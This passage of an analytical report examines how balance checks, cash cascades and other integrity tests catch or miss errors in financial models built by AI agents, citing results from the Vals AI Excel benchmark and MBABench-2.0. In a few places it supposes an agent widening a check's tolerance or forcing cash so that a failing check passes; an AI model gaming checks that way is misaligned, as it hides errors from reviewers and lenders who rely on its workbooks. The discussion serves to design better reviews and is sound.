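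The first method is better for an agent's work. An agent can easily add a missing line once a check has exposed it, but nothing exposes the 3 if both statements take it from the same place.

### Ten versions of the same year

This table runs errors through the small company's first year. The gap is total assets minus debt and equity.

| Error | Cash | Total assets | Debt and equity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
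| None | 135 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| **Caught** | | | | |
| Capital spending missing from the cash flow | 165 | 390 | 360 | 30 |
| Increase in receivables added, not subtracted | 155 | 380 | 360 | 20 |
| Depreciation not added back | 120 | 345 | 360 | −15 |
| Opening equity of 190 instead of 200 | 135 | 360 | 350 | 10 |
| **Missed** | | | | |
| Revenue of 550 instead of 500 | 179 | 410 | 410 | 0 |
| Depreciation of 25 instead of 15 | 135 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
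| Capital spending treated as an operating cost | 135 | 330 | 330 | 0 |
| Debt repayment treated as new borrowing on both statements | 175 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Interest charged on closing debt | 136 | 361 | 361 | 0 |

With revenue wrongly set at 550, profit and equity rise by 50. Customers still owe 12% of the extra revenue, so receivables rise by 6 and cash by the other 44. The error carries through to every line that depends on revenue, so the balance sheet still balances and the check can't detect it.

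Depreciation of 25 is harder to notice because cash is correct. Profit is 10 too low, but the cash flow statement adds back 10 more, so only profit, equity and fixed assets are wrong. The error might not harm a lender interested in cash, but it would harm a buyer who values the company on its profit.

The errors in the lower half are also larger on average. Treating the repayment as borrowing overstates cash by 40, more than any error the check catches. The size of a mistake does not affect whether the check finds it.

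### What the size of the gap reveals

When a balance check fails, the size of the gap is often the best clue to the cause. Financial Edge Training tells analysts always to calculate the gap, then look for a line of the same size on the balance sheet or cash flow statement. In its example, total assets are 149.8 and liabilities and equity are 233.0. The gap before rounding is 83.3, which is exactly the company's cash, so the formula for total assets leaves out the cash row.

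If no line matches the gap, the analyst halves it and looks for a line that matches the result, because an item with a reversed sign creates a gap of twice its amount. Packt's *Troubleshooting*, part of a book on financial modelling, recommends checking the totals first and then doing the same with the difference between cash on the two statements.

One gap can have more than one explanation. Reversing the sign of the small company's 10 increase in receivables gives a gap of 20, but so does leaving out its debt repayment of 20. The first year's gap can't separate the two. Several years can, as this table of gaps from the four-year model shows:

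| Error | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening equity of 190 instead of 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt repayment missing from the cash flow | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Increase in receivables added, not subtracted | 20 | 32 | 45.2 | 59.72 |
| Capital spending in the cash flow for year 1 only | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Machine bought for 40 in year 3, paid for in year 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

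Financial Edge Training gives two rules for tracing an imbalance. A gap that stays the same from the start points to the opening balances. If the first year balances but later years don't, the modeller has probably failed to copy a corrected formula across.

Gaps accumulate because each year's closing cash is the next year's opening cash. Subtracting the previous year's gap from the current one gives the error added that year. For the missing repayment, this is 20 every year. For the reversed sign, it is 20, 12, 13.2 and 14.52, which is twice each year's increase in receivables. A script could compare the row of yearly errors with every row in the workbook, and with twice every row. A match in every period is rarely a coincidence, though a match in a single period may be.

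The gap is harder to interpret when there are two errors. If an agent leaves both capital spending and depreciation out of the cash flow, the gap is 30 − 15 = 15, which looks like depreciation added back twice. A reviewer who compared the gap with the change in each balance sheet line, as well as with the cash flow items, would see that it matches the increase of 15 in fixed assets.

*Balance Sheet Not Balancing*, a slide deck from the training company Breaking Into Wall Street, describes the slow method for such cases. The analyst goes down the balance sheet, confirms that the cash flow statement reflects each line's change once, and highlights each matching pair. Any unhighlighted cash flow line that isn't zero may be the source of the error. If this fails too, the next step in the slides is to simplify the model.

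Operis tells modellers to build one topic at a time, such as capital spending with its depreciation, and not to start the next until the balance check is back to zeros. This makes it easier to avoid having two errors at once. An agent could run the check after each block with little extra work. If a gap appears after the agent adds the debt block, the error is almost certainly in that block, whereas a gap in a finished workbook could come from any block.

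### Every period and every line

The last row of the table shows why the check has to run in every column. The model adds the machine to fixed assets in the third year but records its cost in the cash flow a year late. By the fourth year, the balance sheet balances again. A check on the final year alone would pass, even though cash in the third year is 40 too high, perhaps enough to hide a shortfall from a lender.

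For the 3,653-day DayMonthYear task, Poeltl and colleagues give the example of a $100 expense that never reaches the cash flow. If the expense reduces profit, the balance sheet balances before the day of the mistake and is off by $100 from that day on, so the first column that fails the check marks the date. If the agent had checked only year-ends, a reviewer might have to search up to 366 days to find the mistake.

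In FM magazine's *Excel modelling*, the consultant Liam Bastick gives each period its own test, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. One cell then takes the maximum across the row, so it shows 1 if any period fails. Adding up the imbalances themselves could hide errors, because 40 in one year and −40 in another would sum to zero. The first test in each column checks for Excel errors such as #REF!, so a broken reference also counts as a failure.

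A balance check can test a line only when its value isn't zero. The small company doesn't borrow during these four years, so if an agent left new borrowing out of the cash flow statement, the check would still pass until a user entered a new loan of, say, 40. Financial Edge Training therefore advises putting a number into every line that is currently zero and seeing whether the model still balances. This fits the FAST Standard Organisation's definition of a check as something that shouldn't fail in any business scenario, since a pass in only the scenario the agent built is weaker evidence than a pass across many.

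### How much difference to allow

Excel stores numbers in binary, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. *Intro to Financial Modelling part 12* (Yeldham, 2021) gives the example `=(0.5-0.4-0.1)`, which returns about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero when typed with the brackets. A check that requires exact equality could therefore fail when the model contains no mistake, and people learn to ignore a check that does this.

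Modellers therefore allow a small difference. O'Beirne suggests testing whether the gap is larger than 0.01, or another figure that suits the scale of the workbook. The other two authors round the gap and test whether anything is left. Yeldham's example uses two decimal places and Bastick's uses five. What these tolerances let through depends on the unit:

| A check fails if the gap is | In a workbook in dollars | In a workbook in millions |
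|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | More than one cent | More than $10,000 |
| Not zero after rounding to two decimals | At least half a cent | At least $5,000 |
| Not zero after rounding to five decimals | At least 0.0005 cents | At least $5 |

The house standards in MBABench-2.0 call for figures in millions of dollars. If a balance check used a tolerance of 0.01 copied from a workbook in dollars, that tolerance would equal $10,000, and the check would pass despite a missing payment of $9,000.

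A tighter tolerance is usually safe. If a company's total assets are around $360 million and the workbook is in millions, each addition in Excel can be off by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if a daily model did ten additions a day for ten years and every one was off in the same direction, the total error would be about 10⁻⁹ million dollars, or a tenth of a cent, which is well within a five-decimal tolerance.

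Larger differences usually have a cause that the modeller should fix. If an agent rounds receivables to whole numbers on the balance sheet but not in the cash flow, the small company's gaps are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.14. Unlike gaps from a missing item, these don't build up, because rounding one year's balance has no effect on the next. The agent could make the check pass by raising the tolerance to 0.5, but leaving calculations unrounded, as ICAEW advises, removes the gaps.

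An agent can widen a tolerance as easily as it can correct a formula, so the tolerance should be in a labelled input cell where a reviewer will see it. FM magazine also recommends an input cell, because the number of decimals is an arbitrary choice. The workbook should show the actual difference beside the pass or fail result, because a reviewer can't trace an error from the word "fail" alone.

### Other relations that must hold

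The balance check is one of about a dozen tests of logic that Colver lists. Others compare two figures that should agree for a different reason, and each can expose an error that leaves the balance sheet balanced. A test adds more when the workbook calculates the two figures more independently.

Closing cash on the balance sheet should equal opening cash plus the year's cash flow. This test matters most when an agent has set cash to whatever makes the balance sheet balance. If capital spending is missing from the cash flow statement, such a balance sheet still shows the correct cash of 135, but the cash flow statement ends at 165. The test adds nothing if the cash cell is a link to the cash flow statement. For past years, the company's accounts give an independent cash figure, so a modeller can check the cash flow statement against it before relying on the statement for a forecast.

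Colver's own favourite is a second route to the same cash figure. Lenders to large projects often want a cash cascade, a schedule that starts with money from customers and pays operating costs, lenders and owners in order. For the small company it would run:

| Cash cascade | |
|---|---|
| Revenue less the increase in receivables | 490 |
| Less operating costs | 400 |
| Less capital spending | 30 |
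| Less interest | 5 |
| Less debt repaid | 20 |
| Change in cash | 35 |

The cascade does not use profit, so comparing it with the cash flow statement can reveal errors that a balance check misses. If the income statement counted a cost of 10 twice, the balance sheet would still balance, but the cash flow statement would show 25 and the cascade 35. Colver calls this comparison "particularly powerful".

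Equity should change by the year's profit, plus any new shares and less any dividends. Suppose a customer goes bankrupt owing 10, and the agent deducts the 10 from receivables and equity but leaves the loss off the income statement. The balance sheet still balances, with 350 on each side. But with no new shares or dividends, equity has risen by only 70 while reported profit is still 80, so comparing the two reveals the missing loss.

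Parts should add up to their total, but a balance sheet can balance even when they don't. Suppose the company's revenue of 500 comes from three products that earn 300, 180 and 20, and the agent adds the third after writing the formula for the total. Mazars' *Digital Classrooms* calls missing rows in a sum one of the most common modelling errors, because Excel doesn't extend the range when someone inserts a row just above the total. If the formula leaves out the third product, revenue becomes 480, and the balance sheet still balances, at 340.

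If the workbook also splits each product's revenue by half-year, O'Beirne's cross-foot check compares the sum of the rows with the sum of the columns:

| Revenue | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Product B | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Product C | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 230 | 250 | 480 |

The two half-year totals leave out product C and add up to 480, while the three product totals add up to 500. The difference of 20 is product C's total.

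The same idea works wherever a model groups one amount in two ways. Yeldham suggests comparing fixed assets grouped for accounting with the same assets grouped for tax. If an agent forgot to assign the year's capital spending of 30 to a tax class, the company would claim too little tax relief, but the statements would still balance.

Debt on the balance sheet should match the loan schedule. Suppose someone asks an agent to add a second loan of 40. The agent adds it to the schedule, which now shows 120, but not to the balance sheet or the cash flow. Both sides of the balance sheet still total 360, but debt and cash are each 40 too low. Colver thinks checks are most valuable for changes like this, where a modeller updates most of a workbook but not all of it. He also tests whether each loan's interest matches its stated rate, which would expose an annual rate applied monthly.

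A model of a purchase or a project lists the sources and uses of its money, and the two totals should be equal. Suppose a buyer pays 400 for the small company's shares, repays the company's debt of 80 and pays advisers 10, using a loan of 290 and 200 of its own money. If the agent leaves out the advisers' fee, the balance sheet still balances because the unspent 10 appears as cash, but sources are 490 and uses are 480. However, many modellers calculate the buyer's contribution as total uses less the loan, which would make it 190, and the totals would match despite the error. To catch the error, the agent has to take both the loan and the buyer's contribution from the agreed terms.

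Some tests need only one figure. The small company repays 20 a year, so its debt reaches zero after five years. If the repayment formula is copied into the sixth year, debt becomes −20. The balance sheet still balances because cash also falls by the extra 20, but a test for negative debt detects the error. For a project with a fixed life, such as a mine, every balance should be zero at the end, and anything left over is an item that was never collected, paid or written off in the model.

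A few quantities also have physical limits. On one MBABench-2.0 task, an agent let the share of customers who use a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. No accounting rule forbids this, but a test that the share stays at or below 100% would have caught it.

Human modellers have often included a balance check but few other checks for errors. Colver counted the tests in 11 project finance models sent to his firm, Operis, and all but one tested whether the balance sheet balanced. The three models from banks' advisory teams averaged one balance test, one test of sources against uses, and fewer than three tests of other accounting relations. None of the three compared subtotals with their parts. They also averaged about 20 tests of whether the results were acceptable, such as whether the project met its lenders' requirements, but a wrong model can pass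 those as easily as a right one. Operis earns its income from this kind of work, which gives Colver a commercial interest in the subject. He also counted tests rather than errors, so the survey doesn't establish that models with more tests are more accurate.

### Errors for which there is no identity

All these tests compare one part of a workbook with another. They can't find an error that every part of the workbook shares.

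Wrong inputs are the simplest errors that a balance check cannot detect. If every schedule uses the same incorrect revenue figure of 550, the schedules still agree, so someone has to compare the input with its source.

Agents often misread instructions, and identities seldom help with this either. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of the attempts with wrong answers to misreading. On DayMonthYear, seven agents reported the balance of share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the requested movement in the cash flow, 26.4 million. Both figures belong in a correct model, so an agent can build the model correctly and still copy the wrong one into the answer cell.

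A further 28% came from a lack of professional judgment. Some agents, for example, repaid debt only from cash and left an available credit line unused. A model balances either way, because drawing on the credit line raises cash and debt by the same amount.

The last class is a wrong method applied consistently. Examples from the table of errors are treating capital spending as an operating cost and charging interest on the wrong balance. Ratios are especially exposed to this error because no statement depends on them. In a case from *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work for businesses, an agent calculating debt as a share of equity copied the numerator from a neighbouring ratio. That ratio counted both short-term and long-term borrowing, but the expected one counted only long-term. If 30 of the small company's 80 of debt were due within a year, the ratio would be 0.29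 instead of 0.18. Analysts use both definitions, so a reviewer needs to know which one the firm wants.

Accounting identities are best suited to catching implementation errors, but these caused only 11% of the wrong attempts, and a balance check would miss some of them. One agent, for example, modelled one loan payment too few. If it left that payment out of both profit and cash, the balance sheet would still balance.

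The stronger agents make fewer of the errors that accounting identities can catch. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong attempts. A reviewer therefore learns less from a passing balance check on a workbook from one of these agents than on one from a weaker agent. Rereading the instructions beside the workbook would probably be more useful than testing its arithmetic again.

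## Whether agents given the conventions produce correct models

Each convention exposes some errors and misses others, so it is still unclear how often an agent that works under all of them produces a correct model. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks with results from October 2026, which at first seem to disagree. Agents do well on conventions but badly on numbers in one, while the best agents in the other usually get the numbers right and still fail.

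### Right formulas, wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on the kind of models junior analysts build at investment banks and private equity firms. Financial experts wrote the tasks and expect each one to take a person at least five hours.

Agents do every task in two modes. In template mode, the agent fills in a workbook skeleton, and the grader compares each cell with a reference model. In scratch mode, the agent starts from nothing, and a rubric gives partial credit for passing three kinds of check. Numerical checks compare values with the reference. Formula checks test whether cells refer to the right inputs. Presentation checks cover bankers' conventions for things such as colours and number formats, and whether the agent cited its sources.

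These are the scores of six models on 20 October, out of 100. The last three columns break down the work in scratch mode.

| Model | Template | Scratch | Numbers | Formulas | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80.8 | 72.6 | 64 | 89 | 81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.8 | 69.1 | 60 | 89 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 57 | 86 | 76 |
| Grok 4.6 | 54.7 | 70.8 | 63 | 87 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 69 | 87 | 81 |
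| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 8.1 | 9.1 | 3 | 3 | 37 |

Fable 5.1 ranked first of 77 models overall, with 76.67%. It scored 25 points higher on formulas than on numbers, and most of the other models have a similar gap. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right input cells, even if a wrong value in one of those cells makes its result wrong.

Suppose the small company's revenue should grow by 10% in the second year, and the agent types 1% into the growth cell. Everything else in the model is right.

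| Second year | Formula | Correct value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Last year's revenue × (1 + growth) | 550 | 505 |
| Operating costs | 80% of revenue | 440 | 404 |
| Interest | 5% of opening debt | 4 | 4 |
| Profit | Revenue less costs, depreciation and interest | 91 | 82 |
| Closing receivables | 12% of revenue | 66 | 60.6 |
| Closing cash | Opening cash plus the year's cash flow | 185 | 181.4 |

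All six formulas would pass, and five of the six values would fail. The balance sheet balances at 422 on each side. The score for numbers counts one typing mistake five times, but a reviewer with the source document could correct all five values by changing one labelled cell. If the agent had pasted in the results, the reviewer would have had to correct each one separately.

A wrong formula carries its error into every cell that depends on it. If 89% of an agent's formulas were right and its mistakes were independent, a value at the end of a chain of four formulas would be right only about 63% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows how the same workbooks could score 89 and 64. Fable 5.1 scored 70 on company valuations and on purchases financed mostly with debt, which Vals AI describes as one long chain of linked calculations. It scored 87 on summaries of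 customer data, where an error stays in one place.

Among the 22 highest-ranked AI models, those with better presentation did not tend to score higher for numbers, so presentation is a poor guide to which of them to trust. Their scores run from 73 to 87 for presentation and from 57 to 65 for numbers. GPT-6 Astra has the best presentation of all 77 models, but several models with plainer workbooks got more numbers right.

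The breakdown needs some caution because Claude Haiku 5.5's overall score in scratch mode, 53.5, is lower than all three of its component scores. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the breakdown and the total must cover different sets of attempts. Perhaps the breakdown leaves out workbooks that the grader could not open. Vals AI has archived this version of the benchmark. Version 1.1 uses a different language model, GPT-6 Luna, to apply the rubric, so its scores may differ from these even for identical workbooks.

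### The house standards and the hidden rubric

MBABench-2.0 is closer to the situation of a firm that wants its agents to follow its conventions. Poeltl and colleagues gave each agent a workbook with instructions, assumptions, sometimes supporting data, and a list of questions with blank answer cells. The agent had to build a financial model and use it to answer the questions. There are 101 tasks, and the longest would take a modeller with three or more years of experience an estimated 33 hours. The researchers ran eight language models in up to four kinds of harness each, for a total of more than 20 agents and about 2,000 attempts.

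Every agent also received the house standards, a short file in the style of a firm's internal guidelines. Besides the rules on signs, units, colours and periods covered earlier, the file tells agents to:

- include a linked contents page, a change log and a checks tab with one flag on the cover;
- give each assumption a source precise enough to find again, such as "instructions line 23", or mark it as a judgment with an owner and a date;
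- switch between scenarios with a single labelled selector;
- build for continued use where it is foreseeable, so that extending the forecast means adding columns and changing inputs;
- fit every deliberate circular reference with a switch that turns it off.

The file leaves out most of what the FAST Standard is about. It opens with "Ordinary professional practice is assumed and not restated here." It doesn't ban hardcoded numbers in formulas or mention the corkscrew. Agents mostly used live formulas and corkscrews anyway, so they must have learned these habits before they saw the file.

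The researchers grade the workbooks on a rubric of 129 criteria in 12 categories, which the agents never see. The 14 criteria on error checks make up 13% of the score, slightly more than the 10 criteria on formulas, and accuracy makes up 19%. The error-check criteria cover check rows beside the key calculations, a sheet that collects the checks, a master flag, subtotals that agree with their totals, and no use of IFERROR to hide genuine errors.

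To pass a task, an agent has to answer every question correctly. It may also break only a few of the other criteria at each level of importance:

| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1 |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 |

The allowance exists partly because the language model that judges 109 of the criteria makes mistakes. When finance experts graded 12 of the agents' workbooks, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that the workbooks met. At that rate, a perfect workbook would receive about two false violations, and the researchers calculate that it would still pass 94.6% of the time.

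The judge errs more often in the other direction, since it missed 11.1% of the violations that the experts found. If a workbook broke three highly important criteria and the judge missed each independently at that rate, it would miss at least one about 30% of the time, and the workbook would stay within its limit. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

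OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents lead the results, helped fund the project, and the judge is an OpenAI model. To check for favouritism, the researchers regraded 303 attempts with Fable 5.1. It was stricter by about two points on average, but the gap between an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent hardly changed. The difference between the judges is another reason not to compare scores from benchmark versions that use different judges.

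### Correct answers in workbooks that fail

The top agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none. The most accurate agent answered all the questions correctly 59% of the time on tasks that the researchers rated Medium or harder, and 45% of the time on Hard tasks. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks.

Wrong numbers can't explain most of these failures, because the agent got the numbers right in at least 59% of the tasks but passed only 16%. The remaining failures come from the other 128 criteria. The two benchmarks' results are compatible because a workbook that follows most conventions can earn high partial credit and still fail a pass rule by breaking more than a handful.

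Poeltl and colleagues also report an average score out of 100, which can be high even when the pass rate is low. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at its highest reasoning setting but passed only 8 of the 101 tasks. The score is hard to interpret because an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would get around 50. When all the criteria apply, correct answers are worth 10.36 points, so a workbook that followed every convention but had wrong answers could score almost 90.

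The clearest example of a correct model that fails comes from DayMonthYear, the task with daily statements over ten years. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. Its model contains typed dates and a fixed ten-year horizon, and it breaks when a user changes key inputs substantially. These flaws violate two ultra important criteria, and the rule allows only one.

This workbook would be good enough for someone who wanted only the company's value on one date, but a lender or buyer usually wants more. If the deal slipped by a year, an analyst would have to edit the timeline by hand in a model with thousands of linked days, and the 130 correct answers would be no assurance that the edited version was correct.

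The agent had this problem even though the house standards it was given require one labelled date to drive all date logic. Of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness, 11 built a timeline for this task that users can't extend or change without manual work. The instruction to build for continued use applies only where such use is foreseeable, and some agents may have treated the valuation as a one-off, but the single-date rule applies either way.

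One weakness in this evidence is that the judge assesses whether a model still works under extreme inputs by reading the formulas and predicting what would happen, without changing any inputs. A script that ran flex tests on the workbooks would be a more reliable check.

### Which wrong answers a convention could expose

Poeltl and colleagues assigned one main cause to every attempt with a wrong answer. The last column of this table adds what could reveal each cause in practice.

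| Main cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Simple interest where the task asked for the Canadian compound method | A person who compares the model with the instructions |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Gross profit that includes other income, compared with a budget that excludes it | A person who knows the practice |
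| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Blank answer cells, or #NAME? errors after recalculation | A script that recalculates the file and looks for blanks and errors |
| Implementation errors | 11% | One loan payment too few | Sometimes an identity, a row comparison or a count |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | A share of customers above 100% | A limit on the value |

The delivery failures are the easiest to prevent, because finding an empty answer cell takes no knowledge of finance. A firm's system could reject any workbook with blank answer cells or visible errors and return it to the agent before a person saw it.

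The last three rows add up to 28%. This is a generous estimate of the share that conventions and built-in checks could expose without a person who understands the task, because some implementation errors leave every identity intact.

The estimate depends heavily on the agent. For the 12 agents that use Claude or GPT models, only 15% of the wrong attempts had a main cause other than misreading or poor judgment. For the eight agents that use Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the figure was 48%, and those agents also got more tasks wrong.

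These shares may understate how much the conventions help, because they count only the errors left in the delivered workbooks. If a balance check failed partway through and the agent then found the missing cash flow item, that mistake isn't counted. Implementation errors might be rare because strong AI models seldom make them, or because the workbooks' checks catch them in time. The final workbooks don't show which explanation is right, though a record of each agent's intermediate versions might.

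Misreadings are hard to detect because a model can be consistent even when the agent has misread its instructions. In the sample task that Vals AI publishes, the agent must analyse a software company's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, and count a customer as lost only when the customer leaves altogether. A customer who pays 100 for one product and 50 for another, then cancels the second, is therefore not lost. An agent could misread the rule and count this customer as lost, yet still produce a consistent model.

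| | As instructed | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Opening revenue from the customer | 150 | 150 |
| Less reduced spending by remaining customers | 50 | 0 |
| Less lost customers | 0 | 50 |
| Closing revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue kept | 67% | 67% |
| Revenue lost with departing customers | 0% | 33% |

An agent that counted lost products instead of lost customers would produce the right-hand column. The block still runs correctly from opening to closing balance, every formula could be the same across the row, and the share of revenue kept is right. But the 50 is in the wrong row, so the analysis shows a third of the revenue leaving with departing customers when the customer stayed. A buyer would want to know whether customers left or only dropped products.

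A convention could still help a reviewer find misreadings faster. The house standards call for a source beside each assumption, which helps a reviewer compare numbers, but a misreading usually concerns a rule. A firm could ask the agent for a table that lists each instruction, how the agent understood it and the rows that carry it out. The agent that paid full monthly salaries twice a month would have to write something like "every two weeks: one month's salary", and a reviewer could catch that without opening a formula. MBABench-2.0 does not test this idea, and an agent could copy the instruction into the table word for word and learn nothing from it.

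House standards can also turn some judgment into rules. In one group of wrong attempts, the agents' financial models repaid debt only from cash and left a credit line unused. A firm that has seen this mistake could add a rule for when a model should draw on the credit line. But it can only write rules for cases it has thought of, and experienced modellers are valuable partly because they can handle the others.

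### Written instructions are only partly effective

All the agents in MBABench-2.0 had the same file, and they followed different parts of it.

| Rule in the house standards | Agent that stood out for following it | Agent that often broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Give each assumption a source | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, for almost every input | Kimi K3 in Codex |
| Drive all dates from one labelled cell | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Codex, which typed the forecast years |
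| Link the contents page to the sheets | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the Excel add-in, which listed the sheets without links |
| Set key outputs against outside benchmarks | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |

Even unambiguous bans didn't always work. The file rules out merged cells, but in one bond task Grok 4.6 merged 30 ranges on the cover sheet and 36 on the summary. A script can find these in a second, so a firm has no reason to rely on the agent to follow the rule.

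Agents may disobey some conventions because of how they are worded. In the file, named ranges "are reserved for a handful of global inputs", while the hidden rubric requires names for key inputs. GPT-6 Astra never defined any and failed that criterion, but a careful reader could take "reserved for" as only a limit, which a workbook with no names would respect. Instructions for agents should state what is required as well as any limits.

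*SpreadsheetArena* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It ranks models by which of their spreadsheets people prefer, and Claude models did well. But when experts examined the models' workbooks for finance requests, they found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow good practice in the field, so people's preferences are a poor substitute for inspecting the workbooks.

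### Templates, vendors' instructions and the harness

Besides giving instructions, a firm can give the agent a template with the sheets, rows and checks already in place. The agent then can't choose a bad layout, and a reviewer knows where to find each figure.

The scores from Vals AI suggest that working from a template suits strong models better than weak ones. Fable 5.1 scored about 8 points higher with a template than from scratch, while Grok 4.6 scored 16 points lower. These differences can't be attributed to the template alone, because the grading also differs, and only template mode requires a cell-by-cell match. Grok 4.6 got almost as many numbers right as Fable 5.1 when it could choose its own structure, so it seems to struggle with fitting its work into someone else's.

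Agents also don't always follow a structure they are given. Some assumptions sheets in MBABench-2.0 close with an end-of-sheet marker. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly put its own controls and inputs below that marker, 42 rows of them in one task. A reviewer or script that stopped at the marker would miss inputs the model depends on. A firm that uses templates should compare each returned workbook with the original and list every change outside the areas the agent was supposed to fill.

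Vendors write instructions too. Anthropic's spreadsheet file, for example, warns about technical problems that a firm's modelling standards would hardly mention. A firm probably needs both kinds of instruction and a rule for which to follow when they conflict. The house standards in MBABench-2.0 include such a rule only for the client's brief, which overrides them as long as the agent notes the departure on the cover.

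GPT-6 Astra, given the same standards in both harnesses, passed twice as many MBABench-2.0 tasks in Codex as in ChatGPT. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), a page about another benchmark that also lists the leaders on MBABench-2.0, gives pass rates of 15.8% and 7.9%, or 16 tasks against 8. With one attempt per task, two equally able agents would differ by this much about one time in twelve, so at best these figures alone suggest that the harness made a difference.

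The workbooks support this difference. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra drove its timelines from one date and kept the warnings on its input cells switched on. In ChatGPT, it sometimes fixed the length of the timeline and switched the warnings off. However, the Codex workbooks tended to be too large. One small model comparing leasing with buying had about 122,000 formulas across 1,200 columns.

Accuracy barely changed between the commercial harnesses. Claude models in the Excel add-in, for example, were about as accurate as in Claude Cowork, but they explained fewer of their formulas and misused the colours more often. So the choice of harness seems to affect whether a reviewer can follow the work more than whether the answers are right.

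The reason is unknown, because Poeltl and colleagues couldn't see how the commercial products work inside and did not try to separate the causes. A product may come with its own instructions for spreadsheets, in which case some of the apparent effect of the harness would come from the vendor's conventions.

### A comparison with and without the standards

Because every agent in MBABench-2.0 received the house standards, the study can't show what effect they had. Without the standards, the agents might have built the same workbooks, made more mistakes, or made fewer if the length of the file had been distracting them. The researchers deliberately varied only reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 86.9 at the low setting, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. The effect of the standards could be tested in the same way, by running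 the same agent with and without them.

The test of input separation proposed earlier, with reviewers who search for errors against the clock, covered one rule. A test of the whole set needs at least four versions of each task:

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | The task alone |
| Careful | The task and a request to check the work thoroughly |
| Standards | The task and the house standards |
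| Template | The task, the standards and a skeleton with the firm's own checks in locked cells |

The careful version matters because any extra instruction might make an agent work harder. If agents given the conventions are more accurate than those given the plain version, but only as accurate as those given the careful one, the conventions themselves did not improve accuracy.

The researchers couldn't use the full rubric to compare the versions, because agents without the file would lose points for conventions they couldn't infer. The fair measures are whether the answers are right, whether the outputs change correctly in a flex test, and how well people review the workbooks.

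To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fully correct workbooks from 50% to 60%, a trial of this kind would need about 390 attempts for each version, or four for each of the 101 tasks. Running the agents for MBABench-2.0 cost a little over $57,000, or about $28 an attempt, so testing one agent on four versions would cost roughly $46,000. The reviewers' time would add a good deal to that.

The reviewers should not know whether a workbook is correct, and none should see the same task twice. Each reviews a workbook for a fixed time, then accepts or rejects it and names any error found. The outcome to measure is the share of wrong workbooks they accept. If the standards work, this share falls, because errors are easier to see in an orderly workbook. But it could also rise, because reviewers may trust a wrong model more if it has a clean cover, a contents page and a row of passing checks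 than if it is in a messy sheet. The present results don't rule this out.

The researchers already have verdicts on each criterion for about 2,000 workbooks. With little extra work, they could compare, within each task, how often the answers are wrong in workbooks that break a given convention and in workbooks that follow it. If inconsistent rows or missing corkscrews were associated with wrong answers even among attempts by the same model, a reviewer could use them as a warning sign. This still wouldn't show that telling an agent to avoid them makes its answers better.
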